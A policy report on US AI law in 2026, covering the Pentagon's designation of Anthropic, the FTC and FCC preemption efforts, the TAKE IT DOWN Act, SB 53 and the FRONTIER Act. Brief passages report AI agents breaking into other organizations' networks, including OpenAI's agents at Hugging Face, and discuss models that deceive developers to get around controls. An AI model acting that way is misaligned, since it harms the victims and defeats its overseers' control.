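### A supply-chain law used against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

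The Pentagon relied on two statutes that let the government exclude risky suppliers from sensitive contracts. The first, a defense statute, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, passed in 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Congress wrote both to protect government technology from tampering, and neither mentions a supplier's limits on how customers may use its product.

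In August a federal court in California found that the designation under the defense statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

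Under the majority's reasoning, the government could describe almost any AI developer as a risk, because nearly all of them can change their models through updates or further training. Anthropic stood out because it disagreed with the Pentagon, which is why the California ruling on retaliation matters.

The designation was also a strange kind of AI regulation because the government was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a model. It did not require Anthropic to make Claude safer for anyone else. An agency could instead use its contracts to demand safety tests, but those terms would bind only companies that wanted its business.

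### Testing, incident reports and licenses

None of these federal laws clearly requires every developer of a powerful model to test it before release, report dangerous incidents or get a license.

| Law | Testing before release | Incident reporting | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Possible in an order against one company | Possible in an order against one company | No |
| CFAA | No | No | No |
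| Defense Production Act | No clear duty to test; the 2023 order required reports of test results | Arguable, but no current duty | No |
| Export controls | No general duty | No general duty | Only for controlled exports |
| Procurement law | Possible as a contract term | Possible as a contract term | No |

Trump's June 2 order asked developers to let the government measure their models' hacking abilities and to give it access up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Participation is voluntary. A developer that skips these tests may face a negligence suit or an FTC investigation, but usually only after its model has caused harm.

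Data breach laws generally require the organization that held the data to notify people, but that organization may not know about the breach or whose agent caused it. Hugging Face announced its break-in several days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organizations affected by Anthropic's models had not detected the activity themselves.

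In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that companies must immediately report and fix such incidents, Curi reported. But a task force cannot create a legal duty unless a statute supports it. California's requirement that large developers report certain critical safety incidents comes from a new statute, passed in 2025.

At the House hearing in December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to require tests for dangerous hacking abilities before release and reports of serious incidents. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to find out first where "existing laws are inadequate", and mentioned the CFAA and the laws on fraud and theft. Those laws work well against a criminal who uses AI to steal, but they do not require a developer to find out whether its model could break into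 a hospital's network before releasing it in the United States, or to get permission for the release.

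## Can a federal agency use an old statute to override state AI laws?

States have passed AI laws where Congress has not, such as California's requirement that large developers report critical safety incidents. The Trump administration considers many of these state laws too burdensome, but Congress has refused to block them. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defense bill also failed. The administration then looked for the power to block state laws in older statutes. It wanted to read those statutes broadly to remove regulation, whereas the FDA had read its statute broadly in the 1990s to regulate tobacco.

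### Express and implied preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, so federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate something, or by implication. As Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains, Congress may regulate a whole field, such as nuclear safety, so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Even if it has not, a state law is preempted when nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or when it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

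An agency's binding regulations can preempt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, which had tried to override state rules on how telephone companies depreciate their equipment. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" a state's laws, unless Congress has granted it that power.

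### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), in which he complained of "50 discordant" state standards and accused some states of making companies build ideological bias into their models. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and said states on the list should lose some federal broadband money.

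Trump gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The instruction presupposes that Section 5 preempts some of these laws. He told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC also had 90 days, but they would begin only when Commerce published its list.

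The order did not preempt any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote a few days later that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order seems to reflect this limit, because it also calls for Trump's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Under the order, the bill should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI.

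The order also suggests arguing in court that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But the Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and state laws usually stand until Congress uses it. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

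### The FTC's argument

The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. Both commissioners voted for it, according to the FTC's (2026) announcement. The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. A company that steers its system toward some other aim without disclosing this misleads its customers, which is deception under Section 5.
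3. The company is still deceiving them if it did this to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, so Section 5 displaces it.

The FTC's example of steering is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the commission is concerned with deliberate distortions. It does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, unless a company has misrepresented how often they occur.

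The reasoning works for an extreme case. Suppose a state required chatbots to give a false unemployment rate and forbade companies to tell users about the requirement. A company that advertised accurate answers could not obey that state without deceiving its customers, and a judge could well find that Section 5 preempts the state's law. But no state is known to have passed anything like it. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) wrote in joint comments that the FTC had not identified any state law that requires deception.

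### Have AI companies promised accuracy?

Some AI companies have made claims specific enough for the FTC to check, such as Workado's figure for its detector's accuracy. The proposed statement relies on a much more general promise, which the commission infers from companies' marketing and from the idea that people use AI to solve problems and find information. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcing the statement against them.

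An unsteered model is also hard to define. After training a model on a large body of text, a developer trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The three groups argue that every stage involves choices about what a good answer is, so there is no neutral version that the FTC could tell a developer to restore. They add that nobody should expect a medical assistant, a hiring tool and an educational chatbot to behave alike. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) likewise urged the commission to base any statement on an accurate understanding of how AI models work.

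In 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over a similar promise, the slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Techdirt, FTC chairman Timothy Muris said a challenge would have meant evaluating the news itself, a task that the First Amendment leaves to the public. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output, but a judge would probably be much more comfortable with a case about a specific false claim than with one about whether a chatbot's answers lean left.

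### Does Colorado's law make companies deceive anyone?

The FTC's main example of a state law is Colorado's AI Act, which the state rewrote in May 2026. From January 1, 2027, the revised act will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers will have to give documentation to the businesses that use their tools, and those businesses will have to notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination under existing state law, the act divides fault between the developer and the business that used the tool. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

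None of these provisions in Colorado's act orders a company to change what its system produces. The FTC is concerned that a developer might do so anyway to avoid liability when its customers discriminate. The act would then create an incentive, not a requirement, so it does not fit the last step of the FTC's argument very well.

Suppose a vendor's résumé-screening tool favors people without career breaks and therefore passes fewer women. The vendor retrains the tool to ignore the breaks, to reduce the risk of a lawsuit in Colorado. Under the FTC's theory, it may have deceived employers who expected the tool to look only for the best workers. But the vendor can comply with both Colorado law and Section 5 by telling employers plainly that the tool ignores career breaks and why. Employers may welcome the change, since they can be sued for discrimination themselves and the tool may be no worse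 at finding good workers.

The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may "avert potential deception", according to its own summary, which is reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). This seriously weakens the claim that companies cannot comply with both laws. The conflict would remain only if a state prohibited such statements, and Colorado's act calls for more information about these tools.

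The FTC sets a demanding standard for disclosure. A notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and later advertising could undo a clearer one. Arnold & Porter wonders whether a company could say that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes its Catholic outlook but also promises "the truth". The FTC might decide that the promise cancels the disclosure. If the FTC made adequate disclosure practically impossible, it could recreate the conflict with state law. A judge would then have to decide, without deferring to the FTC, whether Section 5 requires that much.

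Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could also argue that Colorado's act is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5, even if companies can obey both laws, because it presses developers to alter outputs in ways they would find hard to explain fully. This is probably the FTC's best route to preemption, but the same reasoning would make Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, another federal law, an obstacle to Section 5, since it has put the same pressure on employers for decades. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and left Section 5 in place. It is hard to believe that Congress saw pressure to avoid discriminatory results as an obstacle to honest advertising.

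### Can a policy statement preempt state law?

The FTC's policy statement cannot preempt state law, even if the agency makes it final, because policy statements are not binding. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered the FDA's view that its approval of a drug's label preempted certain state lawsuits. The Court weighed that view much as it would under *Skidmore* and let Levine's lawsuit proceed.

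The FTC's view would probably get little weight on that test. It is new, the president ordered the FTC to write it, and its discussion of preemption is very short and cites only one case, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan had required natural gas pipeline companies to get its approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the requirement because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and gives the FTC no comparable control over AI.

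Section 5 is a federal statute, so it can preempt a conflicting state law even without a policy statement. If Colorado sued a developer, the developer could raise preemption as a defense even if the FTC had never written about it. The developer would still have to identify a particular duty under Colorado's law and show how it conflicts with Section 5.

The FTC could also try to turn its theory into a binding rule. A narrow rule against specific false claims about accuracy might preempt a state law requiring companies to make them. A national standard for accurate AI output would be far more ambitious, and the three groups argue that it would fail under the major questions doctrine because Congress has not clearly given the FTC such power. The commission would also have to complete the slow procedure in Section 18.

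The statement may affect what companies do even without legal force. Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias in an AI system could prompt an FTC inquiry, and that businesses that only adapt someone else's model also face this risk. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether complying with state AI laws could affect what users expect from their models. A cautious developer might remove a fairness adjustment that no court would have found deceptive.

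The comment period ended on July 31, and the statement was still only a proposal on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Critics who also dislike state AI laws

Some critics share the FTC's view of state regulation. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agreed that a patchwork of state laws is a problem. The free-market think tank cited a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. It argued that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone.

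But R Street also wrote that Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". It wanted Congress to create a national framework and the FTC not to judge whether AI outputs are ideologically distorted. The International Center for Law & Economics also worried about the FTC acting against disfavored speech, and it concluded that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

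R Street's objection is a good one because the FTC's reading would add federal regulation as well as remove state regulation. The commission would gain some influence over what models are designed to do, and a later commission could use that power for different ends. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation imagine a commission investigating a model over its treatment of climate science or vaccine safety. The proposal is also in tension with Ferguson's free speech objections in the Rytr case and his reluctance to make the FTC a general AI regulator.

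### The FCC's inquiries

The FCC began looking for ways to preempt state AI laws before Trump signed his order. On September 30, 2025, it opened two proceedings about removing obstacles to new telephone and wireless networks, and each included a short passage on AI. In the wireline inquiry, the FCC asked whether state and local limits on AI are "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services". In the wireless proceeding, which was already a proposed rule, it asked a similar question about wireless service. Regulatory Oversight reports that the FCC also invited the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority. This suggests that the agency did not have a strong theory of its own.

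The questions echo section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It bars state and local laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a "telecommunications service". Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said this section might let the agency act against "heavy handed" state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. He also cited section 332, which bars states from regulating mobile carriers' rates or market entry but generally lets them regulate other terms of service.

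Carr has one advantage over the FTC because section 253 expressly preempts state law. But section 253 protects only telecommunications services, and a chatbot is not one because it generates new information instead of just carrying a customer's own. Public Knowledge argues that even the broadband connection that carries the chatbot's answers falls outside section 253, because the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service.

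That ruling also limits the FCC's power to override state laws. When the agency gave up most of its authority over broadband in 2017, it tried to stop states from writing their own broadband rules. Courts have since held that an agency cannot preempt state regulation of something it has no power to regulate, even if the federal government prefers to leave the industry alone.

The FCC's theory might work in a narrow case. If a state required a person to approve every decision that AI makes in running a telephone network, and a carrier could show that the rule left it unable to connect calls, the carrier would have a plausible claim under section 253. However, Congress preserved competitively neutral state requirements that are necessary to protect consumers or public safety. The theory also would not apply to state laws about AI in hiring or sexual deepfakes, because a carrier can obey those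 laws and still connect calls.

Industry groups nevertheless urged the FCC to read section 253 broadly, PYMNTS reported. Twenty-three attorneys general, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, signed a letter opposing this in the wireline inquiry, and 19 signed similar comments in the wireless proceeding. In the wireline letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, they wrote that the FCC could not plausibly claim power over decisions made by software "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". They also objected that the FCC had not defined AI or named any state law holding back a network. They said the FCC would have to publish a more concrete proposal and take comments again before it could preempt anything. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds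 that states are often the first to receive consumers' complaints.

The FCC would need even more authority to adopt the disclosure standard that Trump asked it to consider. Before it could preempt state reporting laws, it would have to show that it can make AI developers report to it, and the Communications Act does not mention AI. Commissioner Gomez told senators in December 2025 that without a federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt". Carr promised at the same hearing to open a proceeding and said he was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025).

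The FCC does not appear to have preempted any state AI law since. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's list of the year's main federal attempts to override these laws included the executive order, a White House plan for legislation and the FTC's proposal, but nothing from the FCC.

### The Justice Department in court

In April 2026, before either agency had finished its work, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the original version of Colorado's AI Act. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's Civil Rights Division, as saying that laws forcing "woke DEI ideology" into AI products are illegal.

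At least part of the department's case did not depend on an old statute. The act exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption authorized intentional differences in treatment without the justification the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. If the court had agreed, it could have struck down the exemption without deciding what Section 5 means.

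No judge decided either question. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes how Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. Legislators replaced the act before the court ruled. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on them, although people were already predicting changes in 2025.

Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department also supported xAI in Minnesota. The state had banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue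 and had not shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, and the company appealed the same day.

The ruling was a practical victory for Minnesota, but it did not address whether an agency can use an old statute to preempt a state AI law. By late November, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court decision on that question.

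### Preemption by Congress

Congress could avoid most of these arguments by expressly preempting state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

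*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 conference in Washington where supporters and opponents of preemption debated such a bill. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wanted one national standard and said that inconsistent rules hurt small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler preferred a federal law that matched the strongest state protections.

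In November Trahan proposed a version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Judges might then have to decide, for example, whether a state law is weaker if it requires faster incident reports but fewer audits.

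## What can a new statute do that a new reading cannot?

Express preemption is one of several powers that an agency normally cannot give itself by reinterpreting an old law. The table gives an example of each, drawn from enacted laws and pending bills.

| Power | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before any harm | California's SB 53 makes developers publish a report when they release a new frontier model | In force |
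| Licensing | The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 require FDA approval before a company sells a high-risk device | In force |
| New penalties | The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets the FTC penalize a platform's first knowing failure to remove an intimate image | In force |
| New rights to sue | A bill from Senator Richard Durbin would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
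| Funding and staff | The tobacco statute of 2009 charges manufacturers fees that pay for the FDA's tobacco work | In force |
| Express preemption | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
| Definitions of who is covered | SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | In force |

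An agency can sometimes find one of these powers in an old statute, but only if an earlier legislature put it there. An agency cannot create a private right to sue, for example. In 2022 Congress gave people a right to sue over real intimate images, and Durbin's bill would create one for "digital forgeries", the term used in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

A new statute can fund an agency's work and require the agency to keep an office open. An agency that wants to test AI models needs engineers, and it can spend only what Congress provides. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that evaluates models, but no statute requires Commerce to keep it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have written CAISI into law. A later secretary could not then have closed it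 without going back to Congress.

### A repair to the medical device law

Some new statutes only fix the part of an old statute that no longer works. A medical device manufacturer generally has to seek FDA review again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That rule is reasonable for a pacemaker that the company redesigns every few years, but it suits software that learns from new data much less well, because the company may want to retrain its model several times a year.

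In April 2019 the FDA acknowledged that it had not designed its device rules for such software, and suggested reviewing a company's planned changes along with the original product. It was also running a pilot program to assess software companies as a whole instead of each product separately. In September 2022 it concluded that assessing companies this way would require a change in the law. Congress passed a narrower change that December as part of a large spending bill.

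The amendment lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan". Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. In its plan, the company might propose to retrain the model on images from new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of scans, and release a version only if it catches at least as many strokes as before. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. It would still have to apply if it wanted the software to look for tumors, because the plan does not cover that.

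The FDA might have tried to reach the same result by reinterpreting "significant change", but the amendment gave it a much safer legal basis, and companies had little reason to sue over a law that saved them paperwork. But the amendment came more than three and a half years after the FDA's first proposal, and the agency took two more years to finish its guidance on plans for AI devices.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

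The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

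The FTC enforces the removal duty. Under Section 5, its older authority, it could have sued a platform that promised to remove such images and did not, but it would have had more difficulty with a platform that promised nothing. Emotional harm, often the main injury here, ordinarily does not count under the unfairness test, and Section 5 sets no deadline for removing anything. Under the 2025 act, the FTC has to show that the platform received a valid request and missed the deadline, but it does not have to prove injury. It can also enforce the duty against nonprofits, most of which are outside Section 5.

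In May 2026, when the removal duty took effect, the FTC began enforcement by sending a dozen websites warning letters urging them to comply. In September it publicized the website where people can report platforms that miss the deadline. In its notice, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), the agency said the duty covers deepfakes and copies. Later that month, the FTC's consumer alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) described these reports as a way to hold platforms accountable.

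The act is deliberately narrow. It does not let victims sue, which Durbin's bill would allow, and its removal duty does not apply to a company merely because its software made the image. Digital rights groups warned that people could use the removal process against lawful images. The act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith and sets no penalty for false requests, so a cautious platform has reason to delete an image before checking whether the request is valid. A new statute can create a strong incentive quickly, but a poorly designed one can lead platforms to remove lawful images.

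### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State legislators have gone further than Congress in regulating the companies that build the most capable models. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to make it more like California's law.

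Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

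SB 53 requires a large developer to make a public commitment, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it, even if no customer ever read it. Under Section 5, the case would depend on whether the promise misled consumers. But SB 53 largely lets the company decide what to promise, so a developer with a cautious framework may risk more penalties than one that commits to very little.

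The FRONTIER Act would replace these state duties with federal ones. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives its thresholds and penalties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not passed |
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
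| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | To the Commerce Department |
| Largest ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
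| Power to stop a model | No | No | Yes, by temporary order |

How much these reporting duties accomplish depends on how they define an incident. SB 53 counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so that part of the definition probably did not apply. Another part covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the circumstances show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury, so that wording would fit such a break-in better.

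### What Congress has done so far

Congress has amended the device law and passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law for developers of frontier models. It had also refused to stop the states from acting.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to tie the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version, then abandoned it because she worried that it would weaken state protections for children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. When Republicans later left similar language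 out of the defense bill, Senate majority leader John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Supporters of preemption have since offered federal duties in exchange. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, paired rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. LawAI called it the best federal framework introduced so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing its preemption and strengthening the government's powers.

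The sponsors introduced the more focused FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of its duties increase with a developer's size. Large developers would need an independent audit each year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", which could examine their unredacted records at any time. The Commerce Department would license these organizations but not the models.

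If a verification organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

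This is close to the kind of authorization that Chief Justice Roberts described in the tariff case, because Congress would name the power and limit how long each use of it could last. A court would find it much harder to call such an order a usurpation than to call the FTC's hypothetical license under Section 5 one. Some of the bill's wording is still loose. For example, the verification organizations would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about almost every part of that calculation.

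A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, took a different approach. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterward. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

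In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan reported in September that they had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

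Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing and on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thought legislation was more likely than most people expected, particularly after a crisis.

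### The risks of writing a new law

The companies with the most to lose from an AI statute also have the most money to spend on shaping it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. New York's RAISE Act fits this pattern. The version legislators originally passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. The amended act has no such ban and caps penalties at $3 million.

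A law that requires what companies already do can still be useful, because it stops a company from abandoning a practice when a competitor does. It also does little to shut out small rivals if its main duties apply only to very large developers. The greater danger may be that Congress adopts the industry's current standards and bars states from adding to them, which could leave the public with less protection than it would eventually have had.

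Companies can also influence an agency after the law passes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that by one 2022 estimate, fees from drug and device makers and other applicants paid for about 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it has met its deadlines. Fees give a regulator a steady income, but an AI agency that depended on a handful of developers for its funding would be in an awkward position when regulating them.

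Legislators may also define the technology badly. AI Now asks whether Walmart would count as an AI company because it develops AI systems for its own use. It also criticized President Biden's 2023 order for setting a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above the largest model then in use, so that no existing system had to be reported. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same number. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the threshold could miss them. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its thresholds by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower them.

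Minnesota's ban on AI tools for making nude images shows the risk of legislating in a hurry. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for such tools or for xAI, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it plainly violates the First Amendment. If a court strikes down an overbroad law, victims can end up with less protection than a narrower law would have given them.

A new law may also repeat an old one. The University of Florida's *Regulating AI systems* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier automated systems in degree, not in kind, and that legislators are ignoring decades of experience with them. In 1962 the tax authorities first used computers to choose returns for audit, and lenders have relied on FICO's credit scores since 1989. This is a good argument against a new ban on biased lending by AI, since lenders already have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Such a ban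 might even do harm if a court took it to mean that the older act did not cover AI. The argument is much weaker for models that can break into other companies' computers, since credit-scoring systems had no such ability.

### The risks of relying on old law

An agency that announces an AI case under an old statute can seem to have dealt with the whole problem. The FCC's headline that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal" is a mild example. Officials who stress how much existing law covers have less reason to publicize what it leaves out, and legislators who hear that the law already applies may turn to other issues.

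The history of data security gives this worry some support, since Congress has left the subject to the FTC for more than twenty years. No one can know whether Congress would have acted if the FTC had done nothing. Industry opposition and disputes over preempting state laws probably mattered more than the FTC's settlements, but each settlement made the absence of a statute a little easier to tolerate.

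Old statutes also leave nobody overseeing the model itself, as Czyz noted. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) address this in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which considers AI's broader risks and how law might regulate the technology itself as well as particular applications.

Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Brookings and Georgetown, takes the opposite view. His *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (2023) proposes an agency for social media, search engines, online marketplaces and similar businesses. The agency would oversee the AI those companies use, but not general-purpose AI. He has since added that it is hard to see how a developer could show that a general-purpose system is safe for every use.

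He is right about that, and a law requiring such proof would probably be unworkable. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act only require developers to look for a few extreme dangers and report what they find, which they can do without knowing everything their customers will use their models for.

### New tools for existing agencies

Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, by Alex Engler, then a fellow there, suggests a compromise. Congress would give existing regulators two new powers instead of creating an AI agency. Regulators could examine algorithms and the data behind them using administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first asking a judge. They could also write rules for especially influential algorithms within the areas they already oversee.

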